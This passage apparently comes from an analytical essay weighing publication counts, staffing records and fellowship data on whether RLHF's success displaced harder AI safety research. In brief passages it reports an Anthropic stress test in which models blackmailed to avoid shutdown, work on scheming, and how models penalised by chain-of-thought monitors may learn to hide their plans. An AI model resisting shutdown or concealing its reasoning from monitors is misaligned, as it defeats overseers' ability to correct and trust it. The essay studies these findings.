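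Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers didn't have the right words in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies unequally. He had counted Anthropic's posts because Anthropic's own site listed them as papers. That is a fair defence of the procedure, but it doesn't make the result more accurate. With all seven of Conmy's additions, interpretability would rise from 24% to 30% of the total and human feedback would fall from 39% to 36%, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to 6.

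The study's window also opens only two months before the InstructGPT paper, and the study gives a single total for the whole period, so it can show what companies favoured in those years but not whether their interests had narrowed. About two-thirds of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that this reflected Anthropic's history more than what companies in general want.

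### Why a company would pick one topic over another

Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company stands to gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives: protecting the company's reputation with customers and recruits, complying with regulation, and making the product more useful.

RLHF does well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult somebody or explain how to commit a crime and, above all, more helpful. Debate and amplification belong to the same category but were years from being usable, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods they could use soon. This is the critics' narrowing claim on a smaller scale, made by people with no particular quarrel with RLHF. The 39% figure can't confirm it, because the narrowing would happen inside the category.

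Companies have weaker and stranger incentives to work on interpretability. Customers hardly notice it, but it impresses the technical people a company wants to hire. Several governments were considering rules that would require some AI decisions to be explainable. A company that could explain its models might benefit from such rules, and its ability to do so might also bring them on sooner. Any commercial benefit is indirect and comes from engineers finding it easier to improve a system they understand.

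The least attractive topic was model organisms, small AI systems that researchers build to show a fault such as deception. The results alarm the public and give regulators evidence. They may also increase a company's legal liability, because courts are more likely to find a company negligent if it can be shown to have known about a fault. Delaney and colleagues found one paper on model organisms and predicted that companies would mostly continue to avoid the topic, along with multi-agent safety and "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start. They added that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might keep studying them anyway.

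Anthropic did continue this research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which catalogues 323 events in the field's history, lists several pieces of company research of this kind within a year of the prediction, including an Anthropic stress test in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In September 2025, OpenAI published work with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on training models not to scheme. So the prediction was wrong about the topic, though the caveat about Anthropic was right. The most likely reason is the values of companies' staff and leaders. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left these out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of topics and expected profit to matter more over time. At Anthropic, at least, researchers kept working on a subject that offered the company little commercial benefit.

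The other predictions were more accurate, as far as anyone can check them. Safety by design did get funding elsewhere. The British government's research agency ARIA put £59 million into one version of it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a separate organisation, LawZero, to work on another. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it worked. In July 2025 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a position paper on monitoring what models write while they reason, which is closely related to control. This is weak confirmation, because signing a position paper takes little effort.

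### Papers at the big conferences

A much larger count, from 2026, goes back far enough to show a trend. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on titles and abstracts, the model sorted the papers into four classes, including AI safety, and gave each safety paper a topic. It found 2,328 safety papers. The number rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS.

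The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. All three conferences' 2024 submission deadlines fell well after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT may have brought people into the field. The timing fits several other explanations equally well, including GPT-4's release and public alarm about AI in 2023.

| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of all 2,328 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
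| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Eight other topics | 226 | 9.7% |

This list separates alignment training from scalable oversight, which Delaney and colleagues grouped together. Alignment training, which would include most safety-minded work on RLHF, has almost three times as many papers. If the companies' 31 human-feedback papers split in the same proportion, about 23 would be about training and 8 about oversight. But company researchers may well choose different topics from conference authors.

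Interpretability has a higher eight-year publication total than alignment training, which counts against the view that behavioural training took over the field. The critics can reply that the total doesn't show changes during that period, and that the trend within each topic is what matters.

Two sources disagree about the trend. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 about safety. In that count, interpretability was already the largest topic in 2020, at 55.9% of safety papers, but fell to 32.5% by 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over the same period.

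The two samples overlap heavily, since the same three conferences supplied 59% of Silva's papers, so much of the disagreement must come from how the two projects defined safety and separated topics. The early years also contain very few safety papers. The three-conference count includes 26 for 2020, and Silva's percentages imply about 34, so reclassifying half a dozen would change which topic came first.

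Interpretability fell from 55.9% of papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, but Silva's percentages work out at 19 papers in 2020 and about 420 in 2025. Agent foundations lost nearly all of its share, but went from 6 papers to about 8. Both shares fell because the field became nearly forty times as large.

By this measure, published safety research became more varied. Interpretability and agent foundations together made up almost three-quarters of Silva's safety papers in 2020 and a third by 2025. A critic could fairly object that these two topics deal most directly with what happens inside a capable system, and that variety is not reassuring if the newcomers all work on something else.

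In 2020, Critch predicted that interpretability would stop being neglected because companies would need it, and that agent foundations would stay about as neglected as before. Both forecasts look right, but the papers don't show that companies were responsible for the growth in interpretability research, and the available evidence on who wrote them suggests that companies mostly weren't.

### Who wrote the new papers

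The three-conference count also records which safety papers had a connection, found by searching their full text, to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders that included the three big companies. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. The number of papers with a connection grew thirtyfold, while the number without one grew from 4 to about 800.

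The 16% is a minimum because the search covered only organisations on the list, and its makers estimate that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even if it had missed half, more than two-thirds of the 2026 papers would have come from people with no visible link to the organisations that started the field. So most of the growth came from ordinary machine-learning researchers, presumably mostly in universities.

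Company researchers are often co-authors. DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. But DeepMind led only 42, slightly fewer than the 48 from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Counting only the papers they led apparently understates company researchers' influence on conference papers as co-authors and mentors.

This weakens the simplest version of the displacement story, in which companies hire the field's researchers and the field then publishes what companies want. Most authors in 2026 don't seem to have been in the field in 2019, so nobody could have lured them away from harder problems. Companies may instead have influenced which topics new researchers choose. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at one of them has a reason to pick a topic its researchers recognise, but Wentworth's tractable problems would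 attract the same student even without the prospect of a job.

Publication counts also don't measure quality. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers built by a former quantitative trader. He started with about 350 papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and kept what a language model confidently classed as safety. He judged most of the papers insubstantial and thought their authors mainly wanted citations and academic jobs. This is one newcomer's opinion, but if he is even half right, the twentyfold growth in interpretability papers may greatly overstate the growth in understanding.

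### RLHF's own literature

These counts leave out much of the research on RLHF because the people who sort the papers don't regard it as safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* instead uses keyword searches of a preprint server. One search covers RLHF, reward models, DPO and preference optimisation in general. Another covers mechanistic interpretability and two of its techniques, and a third is meant to count every safety paper once. The last column below shows the interpretability count divided by the safety count.

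| Year | RLHF and preference optimisation | Interpretability | All safety papers | Interpretability per 100 safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 | 20 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 | 19 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 | 14 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 | 17 |

Before ChatGPT's release, there were more papers on interpretability than on RLHF. In 2023, the first full year after the release, the number of RLHF papers increased more than sixfold, to more than twice the number on interpretability. By 2024 there were about four times as many. This is the best evidence in the counts that ChatGPT's success changed what people wrote about, because the change was large and followed the release.

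It is less clear whether RLHF's growth hurt other research. Interpretability papers grew faster each year, by 17% in 2022, 54% in 2023, 106% in 2024 and 156% in 2025, while RLHF was supposedly crowding the field out. The number of interpretability papers per 100 safety papers fell from about 20 to 12 by 2024, then recovered most of the loss in 2025. This pattern is consistent with ChatGPT drawing many people into post-training first and interpretability catching up later. It could also be a product of the search terms. One of them, "sparse autoencoders", is the name of a technique that became fashionable in the middle of the period, so some of the growth reflects what researchers called their work. The ratio is also only rough because the two counts come from separate searches.

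The *Genealogy* concludes that RLHF vanished from safety conversations because it had succeeded and become part of ordinary machine learning. If that is right, most of the 1,777 papers from 2025 came from people who wanted better language models and would never have worked on alignment, so RLHF did not draw them away from its harder problems. Safety-only counts would also understate how much research RLHF attracted, since a paper on a more efficient form of preference optimisation would probably count as general machine learning.

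The *Genealogy* lists fewer events in agent foundations after 2021. The decline began after large language models had led many researchers to work with existing systems, but before ChatGPT came out. The catalogue is a poor measure of research volume because its author collected recent events more thoroughly than old ones. That bias would make a topic look more active in later years, yet the number of agent foundations events still fell.

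### Narrowing of another kind

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also conclude that company research has narrowed, but they criticize companies for neglecting what happens to AI products once people use them. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A keyword search removed roughly half of the papers, and screening with a language model removed about two-thirds of the rest. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

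Many of these papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. On that basis, safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 12% of the universities', though the companies published less safety research in total.

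Within that research, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and work in both areas accelerated over the period. The alignment category includes both work that makes AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" and research on deception, power-seeking and models that game their rewards. The InstructGPT paper belongs there, and so would a study of a model that lies to its overseers. Growth in the category could therefore mean more product tuning, more of the research that product tuning supposedly displaced, or both, so it doesn't prove that behavioural training was taking over.

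Strauss and colleagues also counted citations as a guide to influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability than any of the six universities. But the citation data leave out InstructGPT, which they acknowledge in a footnote has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise their total for all of OpenAI's generative-AI research, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters. Because InstructGPT made RLHF a standard method, the figures badly understate how much of OpenAI's influence came from RLHF.

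The main complaint is about deployment. Only 4% of the companies' generative-AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. After adjusting for authorship, the companies had 9 papers on medical settings and the universities had 53. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, so the other 96% includes many papers unrelated to safety. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary from the AI Disclosures Project, wrongly describes that 96% as "safety" output that stops before deployment. The 4% also comes from a keyword search, so it misses any paper on these areas whose title and abstract contain none of the chosen words.

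The team blames companies' desire for more usable products and the fact that many of their researchers come from a tradition that worries about human extinction. In the abstract of the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) write that attention to problems such as bias has waned as "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". Critics of RLHF would agree about the commercial imperatives but be surprised by the rest, since they think companies give far too little thought to existential risk. They would see a new paper on models that deceive their overseers as a small step forward, while Strauss and colleagues would see it as more of the laboratory-focused research that already gets most of the attention.

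Silva makes a related criticism in a study of racism against Black people. The study found that 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements. It would be hard to attribute this reliance to RLHF, which, at least in its original form, uses human judgement as the basis for training.

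Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues. But they took some of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from Delaney and colleagues' list, so the two studies agree partly because they counted some of the same papers.

### What companies keep to themselves

All of these counts miss unpublished work, and they may be skewed as a result. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons to think companies don't hold back a random sample. A company may hide a method that also makes its models more capable, because competitors could use it, or a defence against hostile users, because those users could learn to get around it. Companies have less reason to hide interpretability research, which is relatively harmless to publish and helps with recruitment.

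Papers therefore probably understate product tuning more than any other kind of alignment work. A company that spent most of its effort on making a chatbot agreeable and a little on interpretability might publish mainly the interpretability. Delaney and colleagues' 39% could therefore understate human-feedback work inside the companies, even though the category is too broad to measure product tuning.

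AI companies also seem to have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind, and they cite a Financial Times report that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons. If companies stop publishing capabilities work but keep publishing safety work, safety's share of their papers will rise even if nobody changes jobs.

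For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from DeepMind's list of publications. He gave a language model only their titles, and it estimated the probability that each item was about safety. Finke rounded each estimate to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. The share of items about safety was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, but it was falling at Anthropic, which surprised him.

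Titles rarely show whether a paper on RLHF is about product tuning or another kind of work. A classifier using only titles will therefore misclassify some papers, and its errors will tend to favor the same category, so a large sample doesn't average them out.

The sample also had problems. A commenter on a forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* noticed that Finke had left out Anthropic's alignment blog, which carries much of the company's safety research that appears nowhere else. As more research went to that blog, the main site's output would have seemed to shift away from safety. Finke had suggested another explanation, that the people behind products such as Claude Code had begun publishing more. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share, and said the more interesting measure is how much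 of the work on frontier language models concerns safety. Little of that work becomes public. Finke accepted the correction about the alignment blog and said his result was accurate but had a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know.

He also suggested weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help a little. Unweighted counts treat a two-person theory paper the same as a project that occupied a large team for a year. Stein-Perlman, who saw the earlier study as a possible step toward measuring the value of different companies' safety research, wrote that counting papers was the best method anyone had, perhaps along with asking friends for their impressions. He still called it "crude" because it doesn't account for the quality of the papers.

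### Following authors instead of papers

These counts can't isolate RLHF's effect, because much else changed between 2021 and 2025. Language models became much better, and anyone could download fairly good ones, which gave students something to study. Governments set up safety institutes, and prominent scientists began to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Each of these changes would have increased the number of safety papers and changed their mix, even if companies had trained their chatbots by imitation instead of RLHF.

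A more telling study would take everyone who had published on interpretability, agent foundations or scalable oversight by 2021 and compare what they wrote about in each later year, separating those who joined a company from those who didn't. If those who joined moved to post-training and the others didn't, that would be decent evidence that company jobs pulled them away. It wouldn't be conclusive, since people who take such jobs may already have been losing interest in their old subject. The three-conference count would be a reasonable place to start because its list of papers and topics is public, although many early agent foundations researchers published outside the big conferences, or outside journals altogether.

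The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did more than anyone to establish agent foundations, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Delaney and colleagues quote its reason. It had grown "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would produce significant results in time, because it expected powerful AI to arrive first. The decline that followed would appear in a paper count as a loss to the harder problems, but it is weak evidence of RLHF's influence. RLHF contributed to the decision only if ChatGPT's success made powerful AI arrive sooner, and Christiano and Habryka estimate that the difference was a matter of weeks.

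## Staffing records: where alignment researchers went

Companies publish little about tuning chatbots, so publication counts can't show whether a researcher left interpretability to do that work. Staffing records should be better evidence, although many of the figures are educated guesses.

### How many people work on safety

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety in 2022. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the number at about 600 three years later, with another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one.

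McAleese listed 70 organisations that do technical work and looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. He calls his estimate for each organisation "an intuitive guess". After he corrected a duplicate entry, his estimates for the 67 organisations still active in 2025 added up to 604 full-time equivalents.

| Employer | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
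| Anthropic | 40 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2% |
| Meta | 5 | 1% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| The other 62 organisations | 464 | 77% |

By these figures, only 15% of the field works at the four big AI companies, but the company counts are the least reliable in the table and may understate the talent drain. One reader told McAleese that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that his numbers for DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. He replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

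The data also can't show anyone moving into a company, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. His graph gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, for example, the year it started. All the growth after 2022 therefore comes from organisations that started in 2023 or later, which have a total of 243 FTEs. Only five of those FTEs, all at Meta, are at one of the four companies.

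The doubling since 2022 is also partly an artefact, because some of the apparent newcomers were people McAleese had missed the first time. His 2025 list and method would have given 386 FTEs for 2022, not 300, and growth of 56% over three years. A commenter noticed that his revisions to past years always went up, and suggested that the 2025 figure might be too low by a similar margin, which would make the true number 50–100% higher.

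Other estimates are much larger. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training programme, estimated in a forum comment that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", including researchers at major AI companies and in universities.

The choice between these totals greatly affects the argument about RLHF. McAleese's lists put about 110 of 1,100 people at the big companies, counting policy staff. If the real total is 3,000, he missed 1,900 people, and the companies' share of the field could be anywhere from 4%, if none of those people work there, to two-thirds, if all of them do.

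### Who counts as a safety researcher

Post-training staff account for much of the uncertainty. In 2026 OpenAI advertised a job, *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, training frontier models to take fewer harmful or misaligned actions when they act as agents. The job involved working closely with the post-training and capabilities teams and required no background in safety. McAleese's rule would probably count it because it is full-time safety work. A critic of RLHF would call it product-adjacent because customers also want agents that avoid mistakes such as deleting the wrong files.

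Another OpenAI vacancy, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, involves testing models for several faults, including failure to follow instructions and a tendency to scheme. Failure to follow instructions is an ordinary product fault, but alignment researchers were worried about scheming before there were any products. One employee would study both, so a headcount can't show how much of that person's time goes to each.

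Kidd went further in an interview at the start of 2026, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that "all safety work is capabilities work", with RLHF as the obvious example. If he is right, the useful question about post-training researchers is what they would study if customers didn't care, which can't be determined from their job titles.

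### What happened to RLHF's inventors

The table covers a small group of named people, so there is no need to define who counts as an alignment researcher, and anyone can check what each person did next. It includes the six people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced modern RLHF, plus Jeffrey Wu, a lead author on the InstructGPT paper. Jan Leike was a lead author on both papers.

| Researcher | Later career | Main kind of work |
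|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 | Alignment theory, then government |
| Jan Leike | Moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he co-led Superalignment; joined Anthropic in 2024 | Alignment research and management |
| Dario Amodei | Left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which he runs | Management |
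| Tom Brown | Led the GPT-3 paper at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic | Training large models |
| Shane Legg | Stayed at DeepMind, which he had co-founded | Management and research strategy |
| Miljan Martic | Stayed at DeepMind for at least the next year; later work unclear | Research |
| Jeffrey Wu | Joined OpenAI's work on long-term risks; left in 2024 | Alignment research |

None of these seven seems to have settled into tuning chatbots. Leike and Wu went from InstructGPT, a product-adjacent project, to research on systems that people can't easily supervise, as Christiano's defence of RLHF predicts. Amodei, Brown and Christiano had all left OpenAI by early 2021, before RLHF had earned the company significant revenue, so its commercial success can't be why they left.

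Critics can still find some support in these records. Amodei and Brown set up Anthropic, which trains frontier models, and Brown was already doing that kind of work when he led the GPT-3 paper. Christiano himself considered such work the best argument that the early researchers had done harm. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic is a loss or a gain for safety, so counting its founders doesn't resolve the dispute.

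Seven people are also too few to support percentages, since a different choice by one of them would shift the shares by 14 points. They are not typical either, because people who invented a successful method could choose a job or raise money to start a company more easily than an engineer hired for post-training in 2023. The table probably overrepresents people whose moves made the news, because it omits InstructGPT's other lead authors, whose later work is harder to establish.

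Without a comparison group from another part of the field, nobody can tell whether working on RLHF made researchers more likely to work at a company later. Brown, for example, might have trained large models even without working on RLHF.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI first separated production from alignment research around 2020 and 2021, when Ryan Lowe's production team split off. The company repeatedly created and reorganised teams after that. These teams did quite different jobs, but news coverage tends to list their closures together as if they were all losses to alignment research.

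| Team | What it worked on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI moved its researchers into the main research organisation in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Policies to prepare OpenAI and society for very capable AI | OpenAI distributed its staff among other teams |
| Mission Alignment, 2024–26 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams by February 2026 |
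| Preparedness, reorganised in 2026 | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | OpenAI divided its work by subject; it denies disbanding the team |

Only Superalignment consisted mainly of alignment researchers. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company promised the team a large share of its computing power. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Some of the remaining researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

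OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had a misleading name. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026), OpenAI created it to promote the company's goal of making advanced AI benefit everyone. A TechCrunch report quoted on Ftrain describes its job as explaining that mission to the public and to employees. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Closing the team may show something about OpenAI's priorities, but it reduced the number of people studying how to supervise a model by at most seven, and probably fewer.

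AGI Readiness was a policy group at OpenAI. When its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, its economists moved under the company's new chief economist. Meyer (2024) noted in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage didn't say where the rest of the group would go.

#### The departures of 2024

The best-known departure figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work), and that about 16 were left by August 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten researchers who had left that year, including Leike, Sutskever, Wu and John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder whose group Christiano credits with building ChatGPT.

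Kokotajlo's figure is a former employee's estimate that excludes people OpenAI hired afterwards and staff who worked on the safety of current models. OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its safety record, but didn't give its own count. McAleese's guess of 15 for OpenAI in 2025 is close to Kokotajlo's 16, which makes both slightly more credible, unless McAleese had read the article.

At least some of the people who left OpenAI kept working on safety. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, though Schulman moved again in 2025, to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever founded his own company. Meyer reported that Sutskever and Schulman had left to focus more on safe AI. The departure of half the group was a serious loss for OpenAI but a smaller one for alignment research, which may have lost almost nothing where researchers continued the same work at a competitor.

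Many of these researchers left OpenAI rather than staying and moving into product jobs, which is also some evidence against the idea that companies turn safety researchers into product staff. That evidence is limited, because only people with good offers or savings can leave, and some of those who stayed may well have changed what they worked on.

#### Should safety researchers have their own team?

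Two weeks after Leike and Sutskever resigned, Aaron Holmes argued in The Information for merging alignment teams with other research teams. Several AI safety experts had told him that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A researcher who wants to change how a company trains its models needs the cooperation of the people who train them, who may not welcome advice from a team that seems to disapprove of their work.

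There is some evidence that working closely with them helps. In another 2026 vacancy, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, OpenAI describes a team that studies whether people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI uses the team's monitors on its largest reinforcement-learning runs to catch misbehaviour. An isolated group could have invented such a monitor, but running it on the company's most expensive training jobs takes the agreement of whoever is responsible for them. (The same vacancy shows that OpenAI still had an alignment group two years after Superalignment closed.)

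The work can also suffer from being close to training. The alignment oversight researcher is supposed to feed the monitors' findings back into training while keeping oversight reliable and independent. These aims conflict. If a monitor penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may only learn to stop writing the plan down. The second result would look better in a product but make the model harder to supervise. Avoiding it requires leaving a useful training signal unused, and a research team with a launch date has reasons to use that signal.

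Holmes also gave reason to doubt OpenAI's version. The new structure seemed to give more direct power to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who also sat on the new committee that advised the board on safety.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a July memo that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, with the new title of VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

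The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that the dispute was only over whether to call this arrangement a disbandment. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team still considered all the risks together. Specialists in biological risk and cybersecurity might each judge a model tolerable, with nobody responsible for the combined risk unless Jain's office is.

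Both cases depend on whether the safety staff can still choose some of their own questions and report bad news to someone with the power to act on it, and an organisation chart doesn't show either. Mergers also make the staffing record less reliable. Outsiders could ask how many people Superalignment had and who had left, but once its members belonged to a dozen research teams, even a careful count would depend on OpenAI's description of each person's job.

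### Separate teams at DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have separated the two kinds of work more clearly. By 2024 DeepMind had one team for safety training of its current Gemini models and another for the longer-term risks of AGI, and the same person led both. Anthropic has a Safeguards team that handles misuse of its products and separate groups for alignment science and interpretability.

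According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team, which Leike co-leads, was tripling in size every year and had grown so fast that one person had 18 direct reports. If so, McAleese's figure of 40 for the whole company was probably out of date within months. Companies can therefore sell a chatbot trained with RLHF and still expand a separate group for the harder problems, at least when the founders want one.

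Safety results from a separate team can still help a company ship its product. One of Anthropic's research fellows developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic made this method a key part of the protections it needed to release more dangerous models.

The three companies are not a controlled comparison, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to build a company around safety, and some of OpenAI's best-known alignment researchers followed them in 2024. Anthropic's alignment team may be growing because it is separate, because Jan Leike is there, or because people who care about the subject prefer to work together.

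### Where new researchers find jobs

Training programmes keep better records than companies do. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, about a third of them at MATS. Around 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. In reply to a commenter, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, had taken jobs at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

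That is much less movement into ordinary company work than the displacement story suggests. But Clay judged by eye whether somebody worked in AI safety, and he could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who had lost interest in the field would be less likely to do. Several readers were surprised that the 80% was so high, though MATS gives the same figure for its own alumni in its summer 2026 announcement, which lists a total of 446 fellows.

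His 4.5% figure also excludes everyone on a company's safety team, including the jobs that critics of RLHF argue about, so a fellow who now trains Claude or ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests would count as one of the field's successes.

In a 2024 survey, MATS found three alumni from its earlier cohorts who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of them described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The third helped start-ups meant to improve safety. A later MATS analysis of 123 survey responses seems to place between 50% and 100% of each cohort at frontier companies, but in every cohort except the latest, at least as many respondents appear in a column for AI safety organisations. The two columns must overlap heavily or use a very loose definition, so the figures can't measure a talent drain.

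#### Did the companies take people from anyone else?

The displacement argument holds only if companies hire people who would otherwise have worked on harder problems. Anthropic's fellowship is relevant because it is partly a recruitment scheme. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later worked there full-time on safety. If 150 of them have finished, more than 50 became staff, which exceeds McAleese's estimate for the whole company in 2025.

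Most of these recruits may have come from outside alignment research. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or previous experience in machine learning, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Fellows' projects include scalable oversight, interpretability and model organisms. People who enter the field this way to study deception add to the research on harder problems, even if their wages come from chatbot sales.

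Experienced researchers are harder to find. Kidd hears from managers across the field that they have money and vacancies but can't find people who meet their standard. A fast-growing team needs recruits who will soon be able to lead others, and there are so few of them that when a company hires one, a non-profit may well go without.

Many good junior applicants can't find a place anywhere in the field. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made roughly 120 offers, about one for every 18 applicants. Kidd has said that many of the people MATS rejects are very capable and have no better option. Company hiring therefore probably draws few junior researchers away from the harder problems but more senior ones, a difference that a total headcount would hide.

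Kidd also describes a shortage of jobs for people who invent new research directions. Most employers want what he calls iterators, researchers who use experiments to advance an existing line of work. Hardly anyone hires an "ideas guy", because the successful ones already run organisations. The shortage narrows what newcomers can get paid to study, but Kidd is describing the whole field, including non-profits. It fits Wentworth's account, in which work that shows quick results wins out, at least as well as the view that companies are to blame.

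He thinks ChatGPT's success helped the field grow. MATS began in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and he remembers its first cohorts as less sure of their direction than later ones. MATS has doubled in size every year. In his view, the field was so small before ChatGPT that another year or two without it would have produced little more safety research. He saw the new researchers arrive firsthand, though he is not a neutral judge of whether training more of them was worthwhile.

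#### Pay

Higher pay helps companies recruit researchers who have a choice of employer. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that ordinary researchers at frontier companies earn around a million dollars a year, and postdocs about $50,000. A few stars earn more than $30 million. These are rough figures for AI researchers in general, drawn partly from a website where employees report their own pay. Safety researchers may earn less than colleagues who work on capabilities, and non-profits in Berkeley or London presumably pay better than universities.

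The fellowships allow a closer comparison because they recruit similar people for similar work. MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, or $1,250 a week, and covered housing, meals and travel. A reposted advertisement for Anthropic's fellowship lists pay of $3,850 a week, about three times as much, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. MATS offered $8,000 a month for computing in its autumn programme.

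Anthropic can also offer fellows a job when their fellowship ends. According to a recruitment notice for the program, over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. A slightly smaller share joined, so most of those who got an offer seem to have accepted it. Someone who cares about interpretability and has no wish to make chatbots more agreeable could easily choose Anthropic on these terms. Chatbot sales and money from investors both help pay for what it offers.

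## Compute pledges and accounts: what companies count as safety spending

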